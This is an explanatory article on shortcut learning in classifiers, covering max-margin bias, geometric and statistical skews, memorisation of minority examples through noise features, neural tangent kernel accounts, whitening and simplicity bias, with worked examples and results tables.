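Here ŵ is the max-margin classifier, the smallest-norm w that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows like ln ln t in the worst case, so w(t) converges in direction to ŵ. This holds from any starting point and for any sufficiently small fixed step size, even though the objective has no term for the norm or the size of the margin.

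The proof uses the fact that each correctly classified example still pulls the weights in the direction yx, with a strength of about e^(−m) once its margin m is large. As the weights grow along a fixed direction, the pull of examples with larger margins becomes negligible compared with that of examples with smaller margins. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margin, the *support vectors*, affect the direction. The weights then approach a non-negative combination of the support vectors, which is the condition that characterises ŵ. The length g of the weight vector along this direction grows logarithmically because its growth rate is proportional to e^(−g), which gives g ≈ ln t.

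Convergence to the max-margin direction is slow. The training loss falls like 1/t, but for almost all datasets the distance from that direction falls only like 1/ln t, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its training error was already 0.07% after 400 passes through the data, but its error on held-out images still fell from 9.1% to 8.9% over the next 3,600. The fixed step size is partly responsible for the slow convergence. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that increasing the step size as the gradients shrink improves the rate to ln t/√t for linear models with exponential loss. Other optimisers, such as Adam, do not necessarily approach the max-margin classifier.

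On the four points, with weight w₁ on shape and w₂ on background, a margin of at least 1 requires

w₁ + B·w₂ ≥ 1 for the majority,
w₁ − B·w₂ ≥ 1 for the minority.

Adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest-norm solution is (1, 0). The background gets no weight, however rare the minority is, because the conditions do not depend on how often each point occurs. A single minority example is enough. (With none at all and B = 1, the solution would be (½, ½).)

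Gradient descent should therefore end up ignoring the background, but real classifiers still use it. Nagarajan and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the assumptions that all cows are equally easy to recognise by shape and that training never stops.

### Geometric skew

In the four-point dataset every cow has the same shape value, so collecting more cows never makes the task harder. Real data contain some animals that look less typical, and a larger sample will usually include more of them. The norm of a max-margin classifier is one divided by the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example, so each harder example can raise it. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm grew with the size of the training set when they used features computed from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They assume this growth in their theory, and suspect that rarer and harder examples cause it.

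Let w_all be the smallest-norm classifier that uses only shape and gives the whole training set a margin of 1, and let w_min be the smallest-norm one that does so for the minority group alone. When the minority is small, w_min has a much lower norm than w_all because a small group contains few hard examples. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a *geometric skew*. Because of it, a classifier that uses both shape and background can reach the same margin on the whole training set with a smaller norm than w_all. The background supplies most of the margin for the majority, so the shape weight only has to be large enough for the minority.

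A small example shows the saving. Let B = 1, and suppose the hardest majority example has a shape value of 0.2 (times its label), while the hardest minority example has a shape value of 1. Using shape alone, the classifier needs w₁ = 5. If it can also use the background, the conditions are

0.2·w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1,

and the smallest-norm solution is w₁ = 1.67, w₂ = 0.67. Its norm is 1.8 instead of 5. Every training example has a margin of at least 1, so nothing in the training error reveals a problem. But if the hardest majority animal appears on the other background, its margin is 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33 and the classifier gets it wrong. The same happens to every animal with a shape value below 0.4.

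The general theorem bounds the weight on the background for any task that satisfies the five constraints. With B = 1 and r standing for the norm of w_min divided by the norm of w_all, its informal version is

1 − 2√r ≤ w₂ ≤ 1/r − 1

As the minority shrinks, r approaches 0 and the lower bound on the background's weight, w₂, approaches 1. Swapping an example's background changes its margin by 2w₂, so when w₂ is 1, a margin of 1 becomes −1. As the correlation between background and label disappears, r approaches 1 and the upper bound forces w₂ towards 0.

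Between these extremes the bounds are loose. In the small example, where r is 0.2, the bounds allow anything from 0.11 to 4. Nagarajan and colleagues say they intend the result to be instructive, not numerically tight. Their proof supports a tighter lower bound, with r² in place of r and a small correction, which gives 0.55 here. The full theorem also includes terms that weaken the lower bound when B is small, because using a faint background reduces the norm only slightly.

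They tested the prediction on MNIST digits with the same two classes as in Colored MNIST, but without label noise. A fixed random transformation turned each image into 50,000 features, enough to make the classes linearly separable, and one additional input represented the background. The background agreed with the label in 50% to 100% of examples, depending on the training set, but always disagreed with it in the test set. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell as the agreement in training rose. Longer training could not have helped, because gradient descent already converges towards this classifier.

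Nagarajan and colleagues also found the effect in records of 1,892 people, with features such as height, weight and habits. They trained linear classifiers to separate lower from higher levels of obesity. Trained on the original data, the max-margin classifier got every test case right and gave almost no weight to whether a person used public transport. They then drew a biased training set of 591 people in which that feature agreed with the label for all but 10. The feature's share of the weight vector's norm rose from 0.008 to 0.12. The new classifier was right for 99.5% of test cases where the feature agreed with the label, but for only 57.2% of those where it disagreed. The 99.5% accuracy makes it unlikely that the smaller training set caused the errors.

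### Statistical skew

The four-point dataset has no geometric skew, and yet a classifier that trains on it for any realistic time keeps some weight on the background. How much depends on p. Take p = 0.9 and B = 1, and replace the logistic loss with the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves similarly and allows an exact solution. The average loss is

L = 0.9·e^(−(w₁ + w₂)) + 0.1·e^(−(w₁ − w₂))

Training starts with both weights at zero, where every example has the same loss and an equally large effect on each weight. All the examples push the shape weight up, for a total push of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The majority pushes the background weight up and the minority pushes it down, for a net push of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The first step therefore increases the shape and background weights in the ratio 1 to 0.8.

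What happens next is easiest to follow in the margins. With very small steps, the majority's margin w₁ + w₂ grows at the rate 1.8·e^(−(w₁ + w₂)) and the minority's margin w₁ − w₂ at the rate 0.2·e^(−(w₁ − w₂)). Each equation involves only one margin. The solutions are ln(1 + 1.8t) and ln(1 + 0.2t), and half their sum and half their difference are the weights:

w₁ = ½ · [ln(1 + 1.8t) + ln(1 + 0.2t)]
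w₂ = ½ · [ln(1 + 1.8t) − ln(1 + 0.2t)]

| Training time t | Shape weight w₁ | Background weight w₂ | Ratio w₂/w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The background weight levels off at half of ln 9, about 1.1, and does not fall afterwards. At that value each minority example has nine times the loss of a majority example, which exactly offsets the majority's nine-to-one advantage in numbers. The ratio of the background weight to the shape weight shrinks only because the shape weight keeps growing, roughly like ln t. Bringing that ratio down to 0.01 would take about 10⁴⁸ units of time.

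The leftover weight on the background causes no errors on these four points. The shape weight is always larger, so even an animal on the wrong background gets the right label. The leftover weight causes errors when the background is sufficiently more extreme than in training. After 100 units of time, a misleading background value of 4 outweighs the shape; after a million, the value must exceed 12. In tasks where some animals lie close to the boundary, an ordinary swap of backgrounds can also cause errors.

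Nagarajan and colleagues call the imbalance in numbers a *statistical skew*. Their second theorem covers any task that meets the five constraints, provided that shapes have the same distribution in the majority and the minority, which rules out a geometric skew. Under the exponential loss, the ratio of the background's contribution to the shape's contribution then lies, up to constants that depend on the dataset, between

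ln[(1 + p) / (1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t and ln[p / (1 − p)] / ln t

Both numerators are zero at p = 0.5 and increase with p. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues already included the slow 1/ln t decay. The new result shows that a stronger correlation leaves more of the shortcut in place at any given time.

Testing this on neural networks required data with a statistical skew but no geometric one. The control set contained 60,000 images, made by giving each of 30,000 MNIST images one background that agreed with its label and one that disagreed. The skewed set added copies of the agreeing images until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones 10 to 1, for a total of 330,000. Copying an example changes how often it contributes to weight updates, but the max-margin classifier stays the same because the set of distinct examples does not change.

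A fully connected network trained on the skewed set lost more accuracy when the background changed than one trained on the control set. A deeper network (a ResNet) showed the same difference on CIFAR-10 with coloured lines as the shortcut. The two training sets contained the same distinct images, so the difference must come from the duplication. But the ResNet was not completely robust even after training on the control set, where neither skew was present. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect this is due to something specific to how neural networks learn representations.

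### Different skews, different remedies

Repeating the minority examples until the groups are equal in size sets p to 0.5, which removes the statistical skew. It does not change the geometric skew, for the same reason that duplicating the majority did not create one.

To correct the geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues propose multiplying the minority's margins by a small constant, which makes its examples harder to fit. In the small example above, a constant of 0.2 changes the second condition to 0.2·(w₁ − w₂) ≥ 1. The smallest-norm solution is then (5, 0), which ignores the background. According to Nagarajan's slides, this adjustment may fail to correct the statistical skew in finite time, so the two remedies should be used together. Both require knowing which examples belong to the minority. A penalty on the norm of the weights doesn't require this knowledge. It speeds up convergence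 to the max-margin classifier, but that only helps if the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. Other researchers have changed the loss so that it controls the margin. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* (Nguyen, Nagarajan and Neyshabur, 2021) interprets existing methods for robust training as solutions to one skew or the other.

### Harder tasks and deep networks

The theorems apply to linear classifiers on tasks that meet the five constraints. In that setting, Nagarajan and colleagues think the two skews probably account for every failure, because their upper bounds show that the classifier stops relying on the shortcut when the skews disappear. They expect that "many other kinds of failure modes would crop up" with more complicated tasks and deep models. They say the paper's central message is that no single mechanism explains the failures, even in the simplest tasks.

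They extend the geometric argument informally to deep networks. In one experiment, a ResNet learned to tell cats from dogs in 18,000 images, nearly all tinted blue and about 20 tinted green. The tint had no relation to the label, yet accuracy fell by 20 percentage points or more when every test image was green. Their explanation is that the *difference* between the blue and green channels is a copy of the picture that turns into its negative when the tint changes. A classifier that uses this copy gains margin on the blue images but loses accuracy on the green ones. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it for a ResNet. The explanation also implies that checking a dataset for visible objects or colours that correlate with the label can miss a shortcut.

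The max-margin theorem also holds for some deep networks. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to organise machine learning research, cites a 2020 proof by Lyu and Li for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. The theorem does not determine which features such a network uses. Soudry and colleagues note that a non-linear network can have many equivalent max-margin solutions, so further biases of the optimiser must select among them.

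In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva tested whether removing the skews is enough. They built a dataset without any conceivable source of spurious correlation between interpretable factors, and classifiers still did worse on new distributions than on the training distribution. This fits the imperfect result of the balanced CIFAR-10 experiment. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining gap comes from unidentified shortcuts, as in the cats and dogs, or from something else.

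*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a more recent proof for a non-linear network, on a task where the stable feature is perfect but no longer simple. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match, and the third number agrees with the label on all but a small share of examples. Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label by itself, but the third does. The model is a two-layer network trained on fresh batches of data with the logistic loss.

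LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the network's weight on the third input grows exponentially at first and dominates the other weights. The majority's margins are then large, so its examples contribute only small gradients, and learning slows when the network has barely begun to use the first two inputs together. If the minority's share shrinks faster than 1/ln d, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows. This happens even with about as much data as the same kind of network needs to learn the task without the shortcut. For a minority of constant share, they have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the stable feature but also keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons.

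## A strong shortcut among many noise features, and whether the margin is to blame

Giving the background some weight does not by itself cause errors. On the four points that stood for cows and camels, the shape always outweighed the background. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a task in which the classifier depends more on the shortcut than on a stable feature that predicts the label perfectly, so its accuracy falls below chance when the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses. The model is ordinary logistic regression with fewer weights than training examples.

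Each input consists of 300 numbers:

- The shortcut is 10 times the label in 90% of examples and −10 times the label in the rest.
- The stable feature equals the label, +1 or −1, in every example.
- The other 298 numbers are noise, independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

Scaling the shortcut by B makes the model learn it faster, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the size of the input that the weight multiplies. Puli and colleagues included B to match the common finding that networks learn shortcuts first.

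### How the classifier fits the minority

They trained on 1,000 examples and tested on another 1,000 in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. Training accuracy reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed below 40%. The final training loss was about 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser was not stuck.

The trained classifier's test accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut indicated the right label and about 30% where it indicated the wrong one. A classifier that relied more on the stable feature than on the shortcut would score at least 50% on both groups. Yet the trained classifier correctly labelled all of the roughly 100 minority examples in the training set, for which the shortcut indicated the wrong label.

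The classifier fitted the minority examples by using the noise. Each example's 298 noise values form a pattern that no other example shares. If the noise weights line up with the minority examples' patterns, they add enough to those examples' margins to outweigh the shortcut. A new example has a different pattern, so the same weights add a random amount that is zero on average. The classifier has memorised the minority examples, and it relies on the shortcut for new data.

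In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on a very similar task, with and without noise features. Without noise features, the classifier learned the shortcut first, then shifted to the stable feature because only the minority examples still had a high loss. With noise features, it removed that remaining loss by memorising the minority examples, and so kept the shortcut.

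Networks trained on photographs of birds show signs of the same behaviour. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a network's prediction for a training example depends on having trained on that example. The dependence was stronger for minority examples, such as water birds on land. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that interfering with certain parts of a network greatly reduces accuracy on minority examples but hardly affects accuracy on majority examples.

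### Why the shortcut costs less than the stable feature

Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin classifier. We can see which features that classifier favours by comparing the squared norms of solutions that give every example a margin of at least 1. The arithmetic is simplest for a small minority, so suppose that 5 of the 1,000 examples are in the minority and there are 300 noise dimensions.

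With the stable feature alone, a weight of 1 gives every example a margin of exactly 1, and the squared norm is 1. Adding noise features can't lower this norm, because a smaller stable weight would require the noise to raise all 1,000 margins at once, which is practically impossible with 300 random values per example.

A classifier that combines the shortcut with memorised noise gives the shortcut a weight of β/10, which adds β to each majority margin and subtracts β from each minority margin. Its noise weights are the sum of the five minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label, scaled by a number γ.

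1. A minority example's own noise vector adds about 300γ to its margin, because the squares of 300 standard normal values sum to about 300. The other four vectors add or subtract a random amount. Allowing 60γ for bad luck leaves at least 240γ.
2. For a majority example, all five vectors are unrelated to its noise. Their combined effect has a standard deviation of √(5 × 300)·γ, or about 39γ. The unluckiest of 995 examples loses about 130γ.
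3. The margin conditions are therefore β − 130γ ≥ 1 for the majority and 240γ − β ≥ 1 for the minority. Adding them gives 110γ ≥ 2, so γ is about 0.018 and β about 3.4.
4. The shortcut contributes (β/10)², or 0.11, to the squared norm. The noise weights contribute about γ² × 5 × 300, or 0.50.

The total is roughly 0.6, compared with 1 for the stable feature alone. This estimate depends on the allowances in steps 1 and 2.

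A classifier can also combine all three kinds of feature. With the same allowances, the smallest squared norm for such a combination is about 0.38. The stable feature contributes 0.38 to a margin and the shortcut 2.1. On a new minority example, the shortcut's contribution is negative, so the two add up to −1.7. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.44, so the classifier is almost always wrong on these examples.

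A few minority examples are easy to memorise because, with d dimensions and k minority examples, the noise adds an amount proportional to d to each memorised margin but disturbs the other margins only in proportion to √(kd). Nagarajan and colleagues had instead found that a small minority is easy to fit when it contains few hard examples.

Theorem 1 in the paper by Puli and colleagues makes this precise. Write w₁ for the weight on the stable feature and w₂ for the weight on the shortcut. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, for n > N₀ training examples and

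0 < k < n/10, d ≥ C₁·k·ln(3n), B > C₂·√(d/k),

the max-margin classifier satisfies B·w₂ > w₁ with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n). The minority must therefore be small, the noise dimensions numerous relative to the minority, and the shortcut large in scale. Under these conditions, accuracy on fresh minority examples is at most 50%. The proof uses the noise construction above to find a cheap classifier that relies on the shortcut. It then shows that every classifier relying at least as much on the stable feature has a larger norm.

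The theorem does not literally cover the experiment. The proof's value for C₁ is about 5.6 million, so even with 5 minority examples in 1,000 it would require more than 200 million dimensions. The experiment is the evidence that the same thing happens at ordinary sizes. (The simple noise weights above would not work there, because with 100 minority examples they disturb the majority too much. The trained classifier must have found better ones.)

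### Fewer weights than examples

Earlier work often blamed shortcut learning on *overparameterisation*, meaning more weights than training examples, because a model with enough weights can memorise any set of labels. The model in this experiment had 300 weights and 1,000 training examples, too few weights to memorise every label. But the shortcut already classifies about 900 examples correctly, so the model needs the noise features only to correct the other 100.

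The relevant comparison is therefore between the number of dimensions and the size of the minority. Puli and colleagues prove as a corollary that the shortcut can dominate even with d smaller than n, if the minority is small enough. Reducing the number of noise dimensions can prevent the failure. With 200 dimensions instead of 300, a classifier trained on 1,000 examples still gave the shortcut some weight but scored 100% on the test.

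Penalising the size of the weights, the usual remedy for memorisation, did not solve the problem. In a version with 800 dimensions, the best penalty raised test accuracy only to about 50%, and stronger penalties lowered it again. The shortcut's large scale means that a small weight on it produces a large margin, so a tight limit on the norm of the weights favours the shortcut. A two-layer neural network also still had test accuracy below 50% after 40,000 passes through 3,000 examples with 100 dimensions each.

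### Equal margins instead of large ones

The classifier that uses only the stable feature gives every example the same margin. One that relies on the shortcut gives majority examples larger margins than they would have without it. The max-margin criterion allows this because it only requires each margin to be at least 1. Puli and colleagues therefore propose a preference for *uniform* margins.

Their Theorem 2 states that if d < n and a linear classifier gives every training example in this task the same positive margin b, then with probability 1 it puts weight b on the stable feature and zero on everything else. Within the majority group, the stable feature and the shortcut contribute the same amount to every margin, so the noise must also contribute a constant amount. Random noise cannot do this for more examples than there are weights, unless all the noise weights are zero. The remaining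 conditions are

w₁ + B·w₂ = b for the majority,
w₁ − B·w₂ = b for the minority,

and subtracting one from the other gives w₂ = 0. With more weights than examples, the argument fails, because many classifiers then have equal margins and some of them use noise.

The logistic loss keeps falling as a margin m grows, whereas a *margin-controlling* loss falls until m reaches a target and then rises. Puli and colleagues test four such losses. The simplest adds a penalty on the squared score, which equals m² for labels of ±1:

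ln(1 + e^(−m)) + c·m²

With c = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2. If the classifier relies on the shortcut, majority margins tend to lie above this target and minority margins below it. Lowering the majority margins and raising the minority margins both reduce the shortcut's weight. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues introduced this penalty in 2021 as *spectral decoupling*, with a different justification. Of the other three losses, one uses a logarithmic penalty, another shrinks large margins before computing the loss, and the third reverses the loss curve beyond the target. On the artificial task, margin control brought test accuracy to 100% within 5,000 passes.

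Puli and colleagues then trained larger networks on three datasets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the land or water background is a shortcut for the type of bird. In CelebA, gender is a shortcut for hair colour. In CivilComments, mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for whether an online comment is labelled toxic. The table gives *worst-group accuracy*, a model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and shortcut value. The first number in each cell comes from models tuned with shortcut labels in the validation data, and the second from models tuned without them.

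| Method | CelebA (%) | Waterbirds (%) | CivilComments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Squared penalty | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |

Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast first train a model by ERM and use it to guess which examples belong to the minority, then train a second model using those guesses. Margin control needs only one model. Its advantage over both methods is clearest when no shortcut labels are available for tuning. In that setting, all four margin-controlling losses beat all three alternatives on every dataset.

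These are averages of only two runs, and the ERM result of 72.8% on CelebA has a standard deviation of 9.4 points. ERM's results also depended heavily on its training settings. On CelebA, ERM exceeded 60% with only two of eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay, while each margin-controlling loss exceeded 70% with all eight. Puli and colleagues suggest that the better settings work by keeping margins from growing, which would fit their theory. Their loss curves for two of the settings are consistent with this but do not rule out other effects of a high learning rate.

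Margin control did not remove the problem entirely. On CelebA, a model trained on equal-sized groups, where gender no longer predicted hair colour, reached a worst-group accuracy of 89%. In the abstract of the conference version, Puli and colleagues claim only that the max-margin bias they identified "may be unsuitable" for perception tasks.

### The neural tangent kernel

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the margin is not the only cause. Their analysis uses the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which describes how training on one input changes a network's output on another. For inputs x and x′, it is

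K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where f is the network's output and the gradients are with respect to its weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that raises the output on x also raises it on x′. The kernel normally changes during training, but in the limit of infinitely wide networks it stays constant.

Suppose training uses the squared loss and very small steps. Let f be the list of outputs on the training examples, y the list of labels, K the table of kernel values for all pairs, and η the learning rate. Then

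df/dt = η·K·(y − f).

An *eigenvector* v of K is a pattern of outputs that K only multiplies by a number, its *eigenvalue* λ. An *eigenfunction* is the corresponding function on all inputs, and Lim and colleagues treat each eigenfunction as a feature. Let e be the part of the remaining error y − f that lies along v. As the labels are fixed and K multiplies this part by λ,

de/dt = −η·λ·e, and so e(t) = e(0)·exp(−ηλt).

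A feature with ten times the eigenvalue therefore takes a tenth of the time to learn to a given accuracy.

For a linear model, the kernel is simply the inner product x · x′, and each eigenfunction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Lim and colleagues assume that the data form clusters. Cluster k contains a share πₖ of the examples, has its centre at μₖ, and has variance σ² in every direction. (They allow the variance to differ between clusters, in which case its average takes the place of σ².) If the centres are at right angles to one another, the eigenvalue for the direction of μₖ is

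λₖ = σ² + πₖ·‖μₖ‖².

Large clusters have large eigenvalues because their members resemble one another, so a step that improves the output on one member improves it on the rest. For example, two majority clusters might hold 45% of the data each and two minority clusters 5% each, with all centres at distance 1 from the origin. With σ² = 0.04, the eigenvalues are 0.49 for the majority directions and 0.09 for the minority directions, so the network learns the majority directions more than five times as fast. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) similarly derives that a network learns features faster if they often occur together with the label. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) links fast shortcut learning to the leading directions of the kernel.

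A model can learn a shortcut quickly and still not rely on it by the end of training. In Puli and colleagues' task, the square of the shortcut's value is always 100, so the leading eigenvalue is about 101, while the direction that consists mostly of the stable feature has an eigenvalue of 0.36. A model trained with squared loss on unlimited data would therefore learn the shortcut about 280 times as fast as the stable feature, but it would still end with all its weight on the stable feature, because only that solution has zero loss.

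### Why variance matters after training

To explain why shortcuts persist, Lim and colleagues calculate the weights that minimise the squared loss on the clustered data. With centres at right angles, the size of the weight on direction k is

πₖ·‖μₖ‖ / (σ² + πₖ·‖μₖ‖²).

If σ² is zero, the cluster sizes cancel and all four weights in the example are 1. If σ² is 0.04, the weights are 0.92 for the majority directions and 0.56 for the minority ones. The classifier then misclassifies about 0.1% of majority examples and 3.4% of minority examples, compared with 0.6% of each group when the weights are equal. This lowers the overall training error from 0.6% to 0.45%. Favouring the majority therefore improves prediction on the training distribution in this example, so the problem is partly of the kind found in Colored MNIST.

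The same calculation shows what variance changes in the task of Puli and colleagues. Suppose the stable feature equals the label plus random variation with variance σ². With unlimited data, the noise features get no weight, and the least-squares weights on the other two features satisfy

100·w₂ + 8·w₁ = 8,
8·w₂ + (1 + σ²)·w₁ = 1.

The ratio of the shortcut's contribution to that of the stable feature, 10·w₂/w₁, is then about 2.2σ². It is zero when σ² = 0, in agreement with Theorem 2. At σ² = 0.45, the two features contribute equally, although the stable feature alone gives the right label 93% of the time and the shortcut only 90%. The squared loss penalises every departure from ±1, including those that would not change the predicted label. The shortcut always has the same magnitude, so relying partly on it reduces how much the prediction varies with the stable feature.

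Lim and colleagues connect this to margin control. As the penalty c grows, it forces all scores towards zero, where the logistic loss is nearly a straight line, ln 2 − m/2. The total loss is then approximately

ln 2 − m/2 + c·m² = c·(m − 1/(4c))² + a constant,

which is a squared loss with a smaller target. Strong margin control therefore gives the same decision boundary as least squares. If variance leads least squares to favour the shortcut, strong margin control will favour it too.

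The two accounts rest on different assumptions:

| | Puli and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Logistic | Squared, or logistic with a strong penalty |
| Stable feature | One fixed value per class | Varies within each cluster |
| Separation of the classes | Perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Training data | Finite, so noise can fit the minority | Unlimited, so noise averages out |
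| Source of the preference | The shortcut needs a smaller norm | The majority counts for more in the average loss |

They don't contradict each other. Theorem 2 assumes that equal margins are achievable, but they generally aren't if the stable feature varies and there are more examples than weights. The best margin-controlled classifier is then a compromise between examples, and the majority has more influence on it. Real data are finite and vary within classes, so both causes can operate at once.

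The experiments do not settle which matters more. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on Waterbirds with the logistic loss, the squared loss and the squared penalty. Average test accuracy was about 82% with all three. They kept the penalty at 0.1, whereas Puli and colleagues tuned the targets for each class and measured accuracy on the worst group. These differences may explain why only Puli and colleagues found an improvement.

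Kernel theory also does not reliably predict which features remain influential. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that moving a cluster's centre farther from the origin raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight. The features a network relies on also depend on its initial weights. On photographs of cats and dogs in which fur colour was the shortcut, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch came to rely on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the animal.

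### Rescaling the features

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, connect eigenvalues and margins in a single formula. They take the directions in which the data vary independently and rescale each to have variance 1, a step called *whitening*. Written in terms of the rescaled weights vₖ, the squared norm that the max-margin classifier minimises is

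Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ,

where λₖ is the original variance along direction k. Weight on a high-variance direction therefore costs little. A shortcut with a large scale has this advantage, which is one reason it was so cheap in the task of Puli and colleagues.

Training on the whitened data removes the discount. The new problem amounts to minimising the sum of the squared margins while keeping each at 1 or more, so margins above 1 are now penalised. This is close to preferring uniform margins, but the model still relies somewhat on the shortcut. On an artificial task much like that of Puli and colleagues, Holstege and colleagues prove that the shortcut's contribution relative to the stable feature's grows with the variance within groups, as the least-squares calculation also indicates.

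Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on *linear probes*, linear classifiers trained on the features that a finished network computes. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points without using any labels for the shortcut. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words are the shortcut. Whitening helps only if the shortcut lies along high-variance directions, and they suggest that negation words may not.

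## Digits joined to photographs, where the simplest feature is learned first

Models trained on Colored MNIST rely on colour more than shape because colour predicts the label better, and the background affects how models classify cows because it agrees with the label in most photographs. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a dataset in which no feature has either advantage. Each image is a handwritten MNIST digit stacked on a colour photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. The digit and the photograph agree in all 50,000 training images, so there is no minority group.

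Both halves identify the class, so the training labels give no reason to prefer either one. Either half would become a shortcut if the pairing changed and the labels followed the other half. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on these images, and all four relied on the digit and ignored the photograph. They attribute this to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to rely on features that need only a simple decision boundary.

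### Counting the pieces of a boundary

The simplicity of a photograph is hard to measure, so Shah and colleagues also made artificial data. They define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature alone. (*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of a rule's description instead.) In a *linear* feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. In a *k-slab* feature, the two classes alternate along the line in k separate stretches, so separating them takes k − 1 thresholds. A 3-slab feature, for example, has the negative examples in the middle and the positive ones on either side.

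To find out which features a network uses, they randomise some of them. Each test example receives the values of those features from another example drawn at random, and everything else stays the same. The randomised features then carry no information about the label. If the network relies only on them, its performance falls to chance, and if it ignores them, its performance stays the same. The table gives the AUC, which measures how well the network's scores separate the classes. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance.

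| Training data | Simplest feature | AUC with the simplest feature randomised | AUC with all other features randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear feature, many 5-slab features | Linear | 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab feature, many 7-slab features | 5-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit and photograph | Digit | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.00 |

These networks rely on the simplest available feature even when it is not linear, as with the 5-slab feature in the middle row, which needs four thresholds. When Shah and colleagues randomised the photographs, even the scores hardly changed, so the networks' confidence in a zero was about the same whether it was above a truck or a car.

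The networks were able to learn the other features. GoogLeNet, one of the four architectures, reached 95.4% accuracy with only the photographs. The digit was still slightly more useful, but that cannot fully explain the networks' preference for the simplest feature, because on the artificial data the same networks reached 100% accuracy without the linear feature. The preference persisted when there were 249 complex features and only one linear one. Dropout and weight penalties did not change it, nor did two other optimisers on the artificial data.

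Relying on one feature also makes a network fragile. Shah and colleagues found a single small perturbation that made a DenseNet trained on the joined images misclassify many images, and 99.3% of that perturbation fell on the digit.

A reanalysis in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies the claim that the networks learned nothing about the photographs. It treats the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis as a network's most important features, and finds that networks generally do learn features of the photograph. Both findings can be right, because the randomisation test measures only what affects the output.

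### Why the linear feature gets ahead

Shah and colleagues prove that this preference arises in a small case with d inputs. The first, x₁, equals the label, which is +1 or −1. The second, x₂, is a 3-slab feature, which is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1 with equal probability for positive ones. The remaining inputs are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

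At the start of training, the update to an input's weight is roughly proportional to the average product of that input and the label. This average is 1 for x₁. It is 0 for x₂, even though x₂ determines the label just as well, because the positive examples with x₂ = +1 cancel those with x₂ = −1. A hidden unit's weight on x₂ is updated only to the extent that the unit already responds differently to +1 and −1, and this difference is small at first because the weight starts close to zero. By the theorem, after a single pass over the data, the network makes almost no errors on new examples, and its weights on x₁ are larger than those on x₂ by a factor of at least about √d.

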